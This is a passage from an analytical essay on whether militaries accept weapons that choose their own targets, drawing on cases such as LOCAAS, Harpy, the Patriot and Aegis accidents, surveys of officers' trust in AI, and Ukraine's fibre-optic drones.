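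The Navy withdrew TASM in the 1990s, more likely because the missile had lost its targets than because of that risk, though Work gives no reason. The Navy had accepted the risk throughout the 1980s, when Soviet warships and merchant ships shared the same seas. It gave the missile up only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and reportedly rebuilt many of the missiles to attack targets on land. Interest in such weapons revived as China's navy grew. In 2018 the United States fielded a new long-range anti-ship missile, LRASM, which also uses its own sensors to find a ship.

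The two explanations partly overlap. When a captain has a poor idea of where the enemy is, the missile is more likely to miss the enemy or hit someone else, so doubts about its usefulness would have been hard to separate from doubts about its safety. But TASM is weak evidence that the Navy refuses weapons that choose their own targets, since the Navy kept it for as long as there was an enemy fleet to fight.

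The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, whose guided version is the CBU-105 bomb, left much less time for the situation to change because its submunitions finish searching within seconds. They use laser and infrared sensors to search an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet. Its makers stopped producing it in 2016, after Saudi Arabia had used it in Yemen and campaigners had found warheads that failed to explode. The controversy was about cluster munitions and duds, and had little to do with whether a machine should choose which vehicle to hit.

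The US Army also planned to put submunitions that searched for armoured vehicles on a ballistic missile with a range of 190 miles. According to Work, the Army fielded the missile in 1991 but never fielded the version with those submunitions. This does not show a refusal on principle, because the Air Force bought a bomb that worked in much the same way. Weapons programmes are often cancelled for lack of money or purpose, so a list of cancellations will exaggerate restraint unless someone checks the reasons.

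### Why the Air Force never bought LOCAAS

The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a small winged munition meant to find mobile missile launchers, like those Iraq had hidden from American aircraft in 1991. Its laser radar measured the shape of each object, and its software compared that shape with a library of permitted targets.

Warwick, in FlightGlobal, described the last test of an early version that had no engine. An aircraft released it about a mile from a group of tanks and a Scud missile launcher, and it correctly chose the launcher. The test was easy in one respect, because a Scud launcher is a large eight-wheeled truck, which is easier to distinguish from tanks than from other heavy trucks.

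The Air Force then paid for a version with a small jet engine. According to FAS, the Air Force awarded Lockheed Martin a $32.9 million contract in December 1998 for a munition that could fly for up to 30 minutes. FlightGlobal gave a target price of $30,000 each and expected that production could begin by 2004. In March 2003, a complete LOCAAS found and destroyed a target by itself.

Work says that Pentagon leaders nevertheless decided against fielding the munition because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially over larger areas or longer flights. A calculation with invented numbers shows why area matters. Suppose the search area contains 200 vehicles that are not launchers, and the software mistakes each of them for a launcher once in 1,000 times. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If the area doubles and contains 400 such vehicles,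 the chance rises to about 33%. The real risk would be somewhat lower, because the munition might find a launcher before it had checked every other vehicle. Even so, software that rarely misidentifies any one vehicle can still be dangerous when it searches a whole district.

Accounts from the time of the tests support Work's view that control was important. Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* reported that LOCAAS had become the Air Force's top priority for new armaments, but that its future might depend on adding a person to the loop. The reference page *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS* explains that the company added a two-way satellite link after the 2003 test because attacks in which no one could intervene were undesirable in many tactical situations.

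Lockheed built a data link for LOCAAS and the Air Force helped to test it, although Work's objections to the link's cost and vulnerability read as if it had remained an idea. Air Force Magazine reported that LOCAAS flew more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes with an operator in the loop, searching an area and reporting the targets it found. DefenceTalk described an operator using a laptop to redirect the munition in flight towards a moving vehicle that other sensors were tracking. The programme was still later cancelled, according to Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*.

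Fear of an uncontrolled attack cannot by itself explain why the Air Force gave up a version that an operator could control. The added cost may explain it, since the weapon was meant to be cheap. A shortage of targets may also explain it. After the 2003 invasion, Iraq had no Scud launchers left to hunt, and armed drones such as the Predator could watch a road for many hours while a crew decided what to hit. Iraqi and Afghan insurgents could do little to jam those drones, so relying on a link to an operator had few disadvantages.

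Work also did not witness the decision. He became deputy secretary of defense in 2014, about a decade after the tests, and he doesn't name the leaders who decided or give a date. He explains their decision partly by quoting the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, which dates from 2012 and so can only describe a worry they may already have had. A second source is desirable because his paper presents LOCAAS as proof that the United States gives up weapons it considers too risky.

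The redesign is therefore better evidence of restraint than the cancellation. The company had good reason to keep its weapon cheap, but it added an expensive link, apparently because its customer disliked a munition that searched a large area without anyone able to intervene. The customer wanted control after launch because the weapon chose its own targets. The Air Force had not insisted on such a link for the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, which operated for only seconds over a few acres.

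### Harpy and Harop

Israel's Harpy drone also searches a large area for a long time. It flies there, circles for up to a few hours, and dives into a radar whose signals match those in its memory. Several armed forces, including those of China, India, South Korea and Turkey, bought it without a link to an operator. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Harpy-type munitions with Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis as weapons that can, under defined conditions, attack without a person firing each shot.

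Buyers may have found the Harpy easier to accept than LOCAAS because it homes on radar signals, and few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, whereas a truck can look like a missile launcher. But the signal doesn't show whether the radar is on the roof of a school or a hospital. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, makes this point about radar-homing missiles in Jordan Schneider's 2026 interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot who fires such a missile usually has a particular radar in mind and hits it within minutes, but whoever launches a Harpy may not know which radar it will find or what the enemy will have put beside it by then.

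The Harop, a later drone from the same manufacturer, adds a camera and a data link. Its operator can choose a target on a screen, break off an attack and send the drone back to circling. The camera also lets the drone attack targets that emit no signals, including radars that have been switched off, so adding it was not necessarily a move away from autonomy. The manufacturer later also sold a new version of the Harpy, so customers evidently still wanted a drone that worked without an operator.

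*Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* (Bode and Huelss, 2021) gives a reported 2016 attack in Nagorno-Karabakh as an example of combat use of a system that can attack radars autonomously. Azerbaijan reportedly used a Harop against a bus carrying Armenian volunteers, killing seven people. But the autonomous mode finds targets by their radar signals, which a bus does not emit, so an operator almost certainly picked the bus on camera. The attack is therefore good evidence that armed forces use weapons that have an autonomous mode, but not that they use the mode itself.

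### Why Patriot and Aegis can fire by themselves

Armed forces have been much more willing to automate defence. Research traces the American effort to the Japanese suicide planes that attacked the fleet off Okinawa in 1945, and then to fear of Soviet atomic bombers. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air-defence systems, adds the sinking of the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967 by missiles fired from small Egyptian boats. The sinking convinced navies that their defences reacted too slowly to missiles flying just above the sea.

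Because of the Earth's curvature, a radar 15 metres above the water cannot detect a missile flying at a height of five metres until it is about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second the missile arrives 84 seconds later, and at twice that speed it arrives in 42. In that time the crew has to detect it, decide that it is hostile, and fire early enough for a second attempt. No crew can deal with eight missiles one at a time if they arrive together.

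The US Army uses Patriot against aircraft and missiles, and Aegis controls the missiles on many US Navy ships. Both entered service in the 1980s with automatic modes for raids that would overwhelm their crews. The crews can switch back to manual control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

The worst accident involving Aegis happened under manual control. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport used by civilian and military aircraft. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter. Four minutes after it appeared on radar, the captain ordered his crew to fire, and the missiles killed all 290 people on board.

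The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although their own displays showed it climbing. Part of the confusion came from Aegis, which had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain did not know this. The frigate USS Sides, which had no Aegis but received the same radar data, held its fire because its captain thought the aircraft was not behaving like an attacker.

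The Pentagon's investigators concluded that Aegis had performed as designed and blamed mistakes made under stress. Work thinks better automation might have saved the airliner by relieving an overloaded crew. Bode and Watts blame the difficulty of working with such a complex machine. The confusion over the track number partly supports both views, since automation caused it but a better display might have prevented it.

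Looser rules for opening fire also contributed. In May 1987 the captain of the USS Stark watched an Iraqi aircraft for an hour without firing before it hit his ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Navy then gave commanders in the Gulf more freedom to shoot first, which made its crews safer but increased the danger to anyone flying near them. After the airliner was destroyed, the Navy spent seven years studying how its crews made decisions and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays, but it never considered its missiles too dangerous to keep.

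### The Patriot accidents of 2003

Patriot units attacked or threatened three friendly aircraft in the first two weeks of the Iraq war. On the night of 22 March, by British official time, a battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A few days later, a battery's radar locked on to an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot attacked the radar. On 2 April, two Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

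The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radars. The engineers had written its criteria to cover such missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria catch more real missiles but also more friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training made the decision.

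British and American officials emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command pointed to a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the Patriot's signal, and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed their rules. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) also mentioned the fault to Parliament, but said the immediate cause was the Patriot's mistaken identification of the jet. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the British inquiry treated the Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as key factors.

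The same article says that the battery was operating in "autonomous mode", meaning that it lacked the communications equipment that would have connected it to other units. The term did not mean that the machine was choosing targets. The crew had to trust their own screen because nobody could give them better information.

How much the crews decided is harder to establish. The Army's investigators said that people made the final decision to fire, but Bode and Watts describe an automatic mode in which a Patriot can fire without further action once its crew has switched it to "ready". In that mode, the crew may decide only to prepare the system for a reported threat, some time before anyone knows exactly what it will shoot at.

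The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three cases. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the Army had given the Patriot too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The identification problem had shown up in many exercises, and the board was "puzzled" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*) that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

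Yet the Defense Science Board also called the Patriot a substantial success, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system* reported that the system engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Including the two friendly aircraft, the Patriot made 11 engagements, and 18% of them killed friendly aircrew, a rate the Army considered unacceptable.

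The rate looks very different when measured against the aircraft at risk. Coalition aircraft flew roughly 41,000 sorties during the invasion, or more than 4,000 for every missile the Patriots had to stop. If each flight had a one in 20,000 chance of being mistaken for a missile, the crews would still have shot down about two aircraft. The Army had set up the Patriot, and trained its crews, for a heavy missile attack in which nearly everything approaching would be hostile. The same settings are dangerous when almost everything in the sky is friendly, even if the classification software rarely errs.

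### What the Army changed afterwards

The Army kept the Patriot, but new rules of engagement required crews to get specific permission from the Air Force authority controlling the airspace before they fired. Hawley (2017) wrote in *Patriot Wars* that this decision took the Patriot "out of the fight", because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to ask. Hawley, a psychologist, worked on the system for the Army for decades, and his judgement of how it worked in practice is probably the best available. The Army accepted a less effective defence to protect friendly pilots, as those who expect armed forces to refuse uncontrollable weapons would predict. It was able to do so once Iraq had few missiles left to fire.

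Training changed much less. Hawley led the Army's effort to make operators more vigilant, but Bode and Watts report that the trials did not go as planned and led to no major reform. Crews received somewhat longer courses of much the same kind. In the years before the war, the Army had reduced its operators' training and experience because it was so confident in the automatic mode.

Confidence in the Patriot missile rested partly on bad figures. According to official statistics after the 1991 Gulf War, it had destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. A congressional investigation put the overall figure below 9%. Patriot crews had also come close to hitting friendly aircraft in 1991. The German navy had similarly overrated its acoustic torpedoes. In both cases, exaggerated success made the weapon's dangers easier to accept.

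Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a ballistic missile defence uses lethal force. Hawley thinks the law has had little effect on how the Army builds or runs these systems, because nobody has defined the phrase and having "a warm body" at the console seems to satisfy it.

### How many such weapons exist, and how much control remains

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) surveyed autonomy in weapons in 2017. Bode and Huelss use its data to count at least 154 systems in use whose targeting has some autonomous features, and Bode and Watts use its data to estimate that 89 states operate air-defence systems with such features. Horowitz says about 40 armed forces have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s.

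These numbers differ so much because they are counts of different things. SIPRI's 154 can include a system that only tracks aircraft and suggests an order of attack, while Horowitz seems to mean weapons that can select and attack a target once someone has switched them on. Even by his lower figure, supervised autonomy is common, but that figure measures how many forces own weapons with an automatic mode, not how often they use it.

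To find out what operators do, Bode and Watts compiled a catalogue of 28 air-defence systems from manufacturers' brochures, government publications, press reports and existing databases, and studied accidents with four of them. In automatic mode, several of the short-range systems engage a target about six seconds after detecting it. In their view, a person who has six seconds to overrule a machine, and who mostly sees what the machine displays, cannot seriously weigh the decision. They argue that successive upgrades have turned operators from active controllers into passive monitors, and that governments have come to regard this small role as normal without deciding that it should be.

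Their argument about short reaction times is convincing, but their evidence that control has shrunk over time is weaker. Manufacturers exaggerate, secret rules of engagement may forbid modes that the brochures advertise, and the authors ask readers to treat the catalogue as indicative. Accidents are also a biased sample, because the many times an operator correctly stopped a system are not counted among them. Both authors favour a treaty requiring meaningful human control, and they published the study with Drone Wars UK, which campaigns on the subject.

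Two of the four accidents that Bode and Watts studied may have little to do with automation. A Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, but nobody has established which mode the crew were using. In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. The crew had about ten seconds to decide and could not reach their superiors. Bode and Watts think the crew were probably using manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to have confused the two.

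Older methods of air defence were not obviously safer. In July 1943, off Sicily, American gunners who aimed and fired by hand shot down 23 of the 144 transport aircraft carrying their own paratroopers. They had full control over their guns but very little idea what they were shooting at. The most useful remedies that Bode and Watts propose are therefore those that ensure operators understand how the system identifies targets, what is happening around them, and when to doubt the screen, since a veto is of little use without that knowledge.

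### Beliefs and service identity

In *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), Schneider and MacDonald offer a broader explanation of which unmanned weapons the United States bought. Using documents and interviews with participants in the decisions, they cover mines, missiles and satellites as well as drones, from the First World War to the present. They argue that a weapon's performance does not settle whether a service adopts it, because somebody first has to decide what counts as performing well.

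They argue that two beliefs were especially influential. One was that new technology would revolutionise warfare. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for decades, promoted this idea and trained many younger officials who later rose to senior positions. His followers wanted long-range sensors and missiles for a war against a major power. The other belief, which grew out of Vietnam, was that the American public would not tolerate casualties, and it favoured machines that kept soldiers and pilots out of danger. Schneider herself doubts this second belief. At an event at the Hoover Institution, she said that Americans become averse to casualties when they expect to lose a war or don't believe in it.

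Each service then bought the machines that suited its self-image. The Air Force adopted more unmanned aircraft than the other services, but preferred types that fitted its belief in strategic air power. A new weapon also needed a champion to defend it when budgets tightened, and often a war that made it look necessary. The wars after 2001 led the services to favour remotely piloted drones over missiles and mines that were better suited to fighting a major power.

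This helps explain the fate of LOCAAS. It protected pilots no better than a Predator did, and it was designed to hunt launchers in a kind of war the Pentagon was no longer fighting. On this account, the Air Force dropped LOCAAS more because it lost interest than because the weapon could not be controlled. The book is not fully independent of Work's version, though, since Work was among the people Schneider and MacDonald interviewed.

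Wes Hutto, reviewing Schneider and MacDonald for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, calls their explanation of the causes somewhat ambiguous. They credit individual champions most, but in their account those champions succeed only when a war happens to suit them. If Vietnam, the end of the Cold War and the attacks of September 2001 decided which ideas won, it isn't clear how much the champions' beliefs added.

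Carl Rhodes, in a review for the Australian Army, praises the research but thinks it should have said more about what commanders needed. The Predator was not especially advanced, but the services bought it in large numbers because it could stay over one place far longer than a pilot could. He also points out that forces in wartime adapt to whatever works, while culture and procurement rules matter more in peacetime. If he is right, service identity may explain well why the Pentagon passed over a weapon like LOCAAS when no enemy was jamming its drones, but be a poor guide to what the same officers would choose if the links to those drones began to fail.

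## Surveys and experiments with officers and officials

Researchers can ask officers directly whether they would adopt a weapon they cannot fully control, but the answers depend on the question. A person might support developing a weapon for their country but be unwilling to serve beside it, or might trust it only while somebody supervises it. The US Army officer Paul Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve technologies they do not trust, so low trust in a survey does not mean that officers would refuse a weapon.

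### Trainee officers in Australia

In *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Galliott and Wyatt report a survey of more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019. They asked the trainees how willing they would be to deploy on a combat mission with four kinds of potentially lethal robot.

| What the robot can do | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with it |
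|---|---|
| Nothing unless an operator controls it | 3% |
| Some preprogrammed functions, under an operator's control | 6% |
| Decide how to use force in set areas without direct human oversight | About 32% |
| Set its own tasks anywhere without human input, and learn from its mistakes | About 47% |

Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a significant majority would not deploy with a fully autonomous weapon, the last kind in the table, but their figures do not support this. The figures are 41.9% for the navy, 48.2% for the army and 50% for the air force, or about 47% when weighted by group size.

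The answers about the third robot matter more for adoption. Galliott and Wyatt compare it to a semi-autonomous weapon, but it decides how to use force in an area without oversight, which is closer to what the Pentagon calls an autonomous weapon. Of the trainees, 51.7% were willing or somewhat willing to deploy with the third robot. The fourth robot is nearer to science fiction. Trainees who rejected it may have disliked its unlimited area of operation and changing behaviour more than its freedom to choose a target.

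When Galliott and Wyatt asked trainees about risks, over 86% rated the accuracy of targeting as important and 83% rated safety as important. Fewer said the same of loss of human control (75.5%) and problems of accountability (59.4%). The lower figure for accountability counts against the argument that officers will refuse autonomous weapons because they would be blamed for the results. Among the benefits, between 83% and 89% of trainees rated protecting their own forces, allies and civilians as important, while only 26.5% rated saving money as important.

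The question was about deploying alongside a robot, so the trainees were imagining a machine that could hurt them if it malfunctioned. Their answers are little evidence of whether they would release one over a distant area. Nearly all of them were aged 18 to 24 and had not yet held a command. Some may also have reacted to lethal robots in general, since 27 were reluctant to deploy even with one whose operator controlled everything. Galliott and Wyatt doubt that the same people would refuse to serve with a Phalanx gun or a Reaper drone.

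### What changes senior officers' trust

The officers in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) were much closer to the people who make decisions. They were students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, mostly aged 36 to 55, and the American armed forces will choose future generals and admirals from among them. *Trust but Verify*, a Modern War Institute article about the same experiment, reports nearly 100 usable responses and acknowledges that the sample does not represent the American armed forces as a whole.

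Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war against a peer adversary. Lushenko varied nine features of the technology at random, and the officers rated their trust in it from one to five. Because the features varied independently, he could estimate how much each one changed the average rating. The table shows his results converted to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 100 (strong trust).

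| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| From shared control to full autonomy | −9 |
| From moderate to maximum precision | +11 |
| From the fewest to the most civilian deaths | −31 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +9 |
| From a medium to a high contribution to the mission | +5 |
| From strikes to gathering intelligence | +7 |
| From use by a partner, Saudi Arabia, to use by China or Russia | No clear effect |

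Full autonomy reduced the officers' trust, but their average rating stayed above neutral. On a scale where 50 is neutral, they gave fully autonomous systems an average of 59 and systems that kept some human control an average of 68. However, the average for fully autonomous systems includes uses such as relaying messages, and combining full autonomy with strikes lowered trust by 12 points.

If the effects simply add up, raising precision from moderate to maximum would more than offset the effect of full autonomy in general, and nearly offset it in strikes. One officer wanted precision above 95% from a strike system with no human to hold accountable. Others ruled out full autonomy, including one who wrote that AI should never have the final decision to attack. The averages suggest that many officers would trade some control for better performance, as those who predict acceptance expect, but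 they do not show that some officers would refuse.

The officers trusted technologies that shared control between people and machines more than manually operated ones, so they did not want as much control as possible. Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect in the table, which is evidence that officers care about errors even when the people harmed are bystanders.

Officers who thought Congress should approve the use of AI also tended to trust it more. Lushenko suggests that political approval may help shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. If he is right, rules can make officers more willing to accept a weapon by spreading responsibility for it.

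Lushenko presents the experiment as evidence about AI in strategic decisions. But it described a technology that an army uses in battle, so the results are probably better evidence about weapons and other battlefield equipment than about advice to presidents. He points out that a survey cannot reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

In November 2023 he repeated the experiment with nearly 500 cadets training to be officers at American universities. According to Modern War Institute, the cadets trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to work with inaccurate ones, particularly when those contributed a lot to the mission. A survey taken at one time can't show whether a force will become more accepting as these cadets are promoted, or whether the cadets will become more cautious with experience.

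### Rivals and better performance

More Americans support developing AI weapons if another country is developing them. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll of 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, in which 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% when Gallup asked about developing them if another country were doing so.

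A rival's use of the technology had no such effect on the war college officers. The two results are compatible because the questions differed. A rival's weapon gives a country a reason to build its own, but it does not make the country's own weapon more reliable, and trust is mostly a judgment of reliability. One officer saw Chinese use as a reason for distrust, because China might have developed countermeasures too. Every description also began with a war against a peer adversary, so the experiment could not show how the officers would have answered without a rival.

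The evidence on weapons that outperform human-controlled ones also comes mainly from civilians. In a 2016 experiment by Michael Horowitz, summarised by Galliott and Wyatt, 48% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons at first. Opposition fell to 27% when the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones. Because the question combined these two advantages, the experiment can't show how much of the drop was due to performance.

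None of these studies asked participants to choose between a remotely controlled weapon that jamming often defeats and an autonomous weapon that sometimes hits the wrong target, which is the choice that matters most in the example with invented numbers. A wargame could present that choice by having an umpire cut the players' radio links more and more often. Players would at least see the consequences of their choices, though they would not bear them.

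### An experiment with wrong advice

Officers who say they want control may still defer to a machine, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, some of it wrong, that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

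For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used 702 people from an earlier experiment by Kahn and Horowitz, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did the same task in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the earlier experiment, people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much.

On the easier pictures, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for the public. These rates include trials in which the advice was correct. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for other differences, they estimated that it misled cadets 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

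The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively trained and tested (8.5% of cases) than when they described it as still being tested (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. These results offer some hope that training can prevent over-reliance, but there are other possible explanations. In practice rounds the public identified only 52% of aircraft correctly, close to chance, while the cadets identified 77%, so the public had more reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference between the groups, but the cadets may also have taken the task more seriously. They also did it three years after the public, by which time chatbots had probably made AI's mistakes more familiar.

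Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI about equally often, in 44% to 45% of trials, and treat this as a sign of distrust. The figure is probably misleading, because the analysis appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. It covers 516 trials, which is close to the total number of easy tasks in which cadets received AI advice (about four-ninths of 1,180, or roughly 520). A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would then count as having rejected the AI's advice. The researchers also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI.

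The experiment did not test whether cadets would miss a threat because the machine had given no warning. It also lasted only about 12 minutes, whereas a crew may spend weeks watching a screen with a machine that is nearly always right. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A more accurate weapon could therefore make its operators less able to catch its rare mistakes.

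### Do attitudes predict adoption?

None of these surveys covered the officials who approve and buy weapons. Trainee officers will not decide what their service buys for decades, if ever, though the war college students may do so sooner. Respondents also face no consequences for turning down an imaginary weapon. No study appears to have measured whether armed forces later adopt more autonomous weapons if their officers trust such weapons more.

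The history of drones is a reason to doubt that the link between soldiers' preferences and the weapons armed forces use is strong. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) recounts a survey from about a decade ago, in which Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald questioned the American soldiers who direct air strikes near ground troops. The soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones, even when the two had identical capabilities. Drone operators disputed the findings, and the armed forces kept using drones despite the soldiers' preference. A person controlled both kinds of aircraft throughout the attack, so the preference cannot have been about whether a human chose the target. The soldiers seem to have wanted a pilot who was there with them.

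Horowitz offers a theory of why trust in a new technology diverges from its performance. At first people expect too much of the technology and rely on it before it is ready. Disappointment or accidents then make them distrust it, even as it improves, and their expectations match what it can do only after they gain experience. He cites Union generals in the American Civil War as an example of excessive distrust, because they preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well.

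On this theory, a force might adopt an autonomous weapon too early and later refuse a much better one. Horowitz calls the model notional. It is hard to use for prediction because nobody can tell whether officers trust a weapon too much without an independent measure of how well it works. The inflated claims for the Patriot after 1991 show how difficult it can be to get such a measure. Horowitz also thinks a little too much distrust could be useful in detecting missile attacks, where it would guard against over-reliance.

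Time pressure could widen the gap between officers' attitudes and their conduct. Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, argue that officers will not keep up with the number of decisions in a fast war fought with AI. They expect officers to approve recommendations in batches, accept them without proper checks, or change the system's settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. Officers could do this while sincerely believing that a human should decide. Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons that kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. Their argument is plausible, but it rests on psychology and a few examples, not on an experiment comparing what officers said with what they did under pressure.

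One of their examples is Lavender, an Israeli system that recommended people as targets in Gaza. They quote a user who spent 20 seconds on each target and said he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders made the main decision about how far to rely on the machine. An experiment on individual cadets cannot detect that kind of over-reliance, because an officer who follows a rule to accept the machine's recommendations is obeying orders, whether or not he trusts the machine.

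## What armed forces have fielded and permitted since 2022

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, soldiers in Ukraine have faced a choice between drones that jamming often defeats and drones that can finish an attack on their own. No survey has offered officers this choice. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. Both sides also jam the radio signals that steer each other's drones, so the war is the closest thing to a natural test of whether armed forces give up control when it becomes hard to keep.

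A pilot usually flies a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. Jammers near the target can drown out the pilot's commands, and hills or buildings block the signal as the drone descends, so the link tends to fail in the last few hundred metres. Units also lose drones to their own side's jammers because those in the same sector don't coordinate when they turn jammers on, the Kyiv Independent reports.

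The Royal United Services Institute, a London research organisation, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. In the earlier example, a force should give up its link once jamming defeats more than 60% of attacks. Jamming caused only some of the Ukrainian failures, but both armies may have been near that threshold on parts of the front.

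### Fibre-optic cable

A glass fibre can replace a drone's radio link. The fibre unwinds from a spool on the drone, and pulses of light carry commands and video through it. Because there is no radio signal, the enemy cannot jam the link or detect the drone by its transmissions. The operator can pick a target, follow it and break off the attack at any time before impact. The Germans designed a wire link for the Hs 293 bomb in the 1940s, also to prevent jamming, but never used it in combat.

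A fibre-optic drone's range depends on how much fibre it can lift and how much light reaches the other end. According to UAS Vision's *Accuracy Comparison of Ukrainian and Russian Fiber Optic Drones*, Russian drones use wavelengths that fade two and a half times more slowly than those in Ukrainian drones, and a transmitter twice as powerful. If the Russian light loses about 4.5% of its strength per kilometre, a typical figure for good fibre, 40% is left after 20 kilometres, compared with 10% of the Ukrainian light. Ukrainian manufacturers tended to avoid the better parts because they cost more.

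The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, puts the range at over 30 kilometres. The manufacturer Ptashka Drones claims up to 50, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones fly 50 km on fiber optic cable*, and has released combat footage, which is evidence of the hits but not of the distance. Success rates are even less certain. TS2 Space, a company website, cites Ukrainian intelligence for a rate of about 80% for Russian drones at 20 kilometres, and gives 10 to 30% for early Ukrainian models at 15 kilometres. It doesn't give the number of launches behind either figure.

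Russian fibre-optic drones helped drive Ukrainian troops out of Russia's Kursk region by March 2025. The Atlantic Council found that a disproportionate share of the strike videos that Russian war bloggers posted came from Kursk, but bloggers rarely post failures. Better evidence comes from Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, who conceded that Russia led in both the number and range of these drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025).

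Ukraine then bought fibre-optic drones on a very large scale. According to defence ministry figures in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026), the military received 374,000 through the central procurement agency in 2025, and more than 92% of that number in under four months of 2026. The monthly rate rose from about 31,000 to more than 86,000, not counting drones that units bought for themselves. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, reports that Russia produced more than Ukraine in 2025. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) claims that 32% of Ukrainian drones and 24% of Russian ones now use fibre, but gives no source.

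Fibre became much more expensive over the same period. The ministry said that prices had risen and fluctuated by two to six times, and it let manufacturers adjust their contracts. Such increases could make a fibre-optic drone more expensive per hit than a radio drone, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. If a $500 radio drone hits once in four attempts, each hit costs $2,000. If a $1,000 fibre-optic drone, including $400 of fibre, hits seven times in ten, each hit costs about $1,400. If the price of fibre then rises to six times its original level, the drone costs $3,000 and each hit about $4,300.

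Ukraine more than doubled its monthly purchases even though fibre prices were rising, so it was evidently willing to pay for a control link that worked. Fibre also appealed because it gives clearer video and makes the drone harder to detect.

### Guidance for the last part of the flight

A drone can also get round jamming with a small onboard computer. The pilot flies by radio, marks a target on the video and lets the computer take over. The computer stores the marked patch of the picture, finds the closest match in each new frame, and steers to keep it in the centre. At 25 metres per second, the drone covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. If jamming has cut the link, the pilot cannot call off the attack during that time, even if the computer loses the target in smoke or switches to a similar vehicle beside it.

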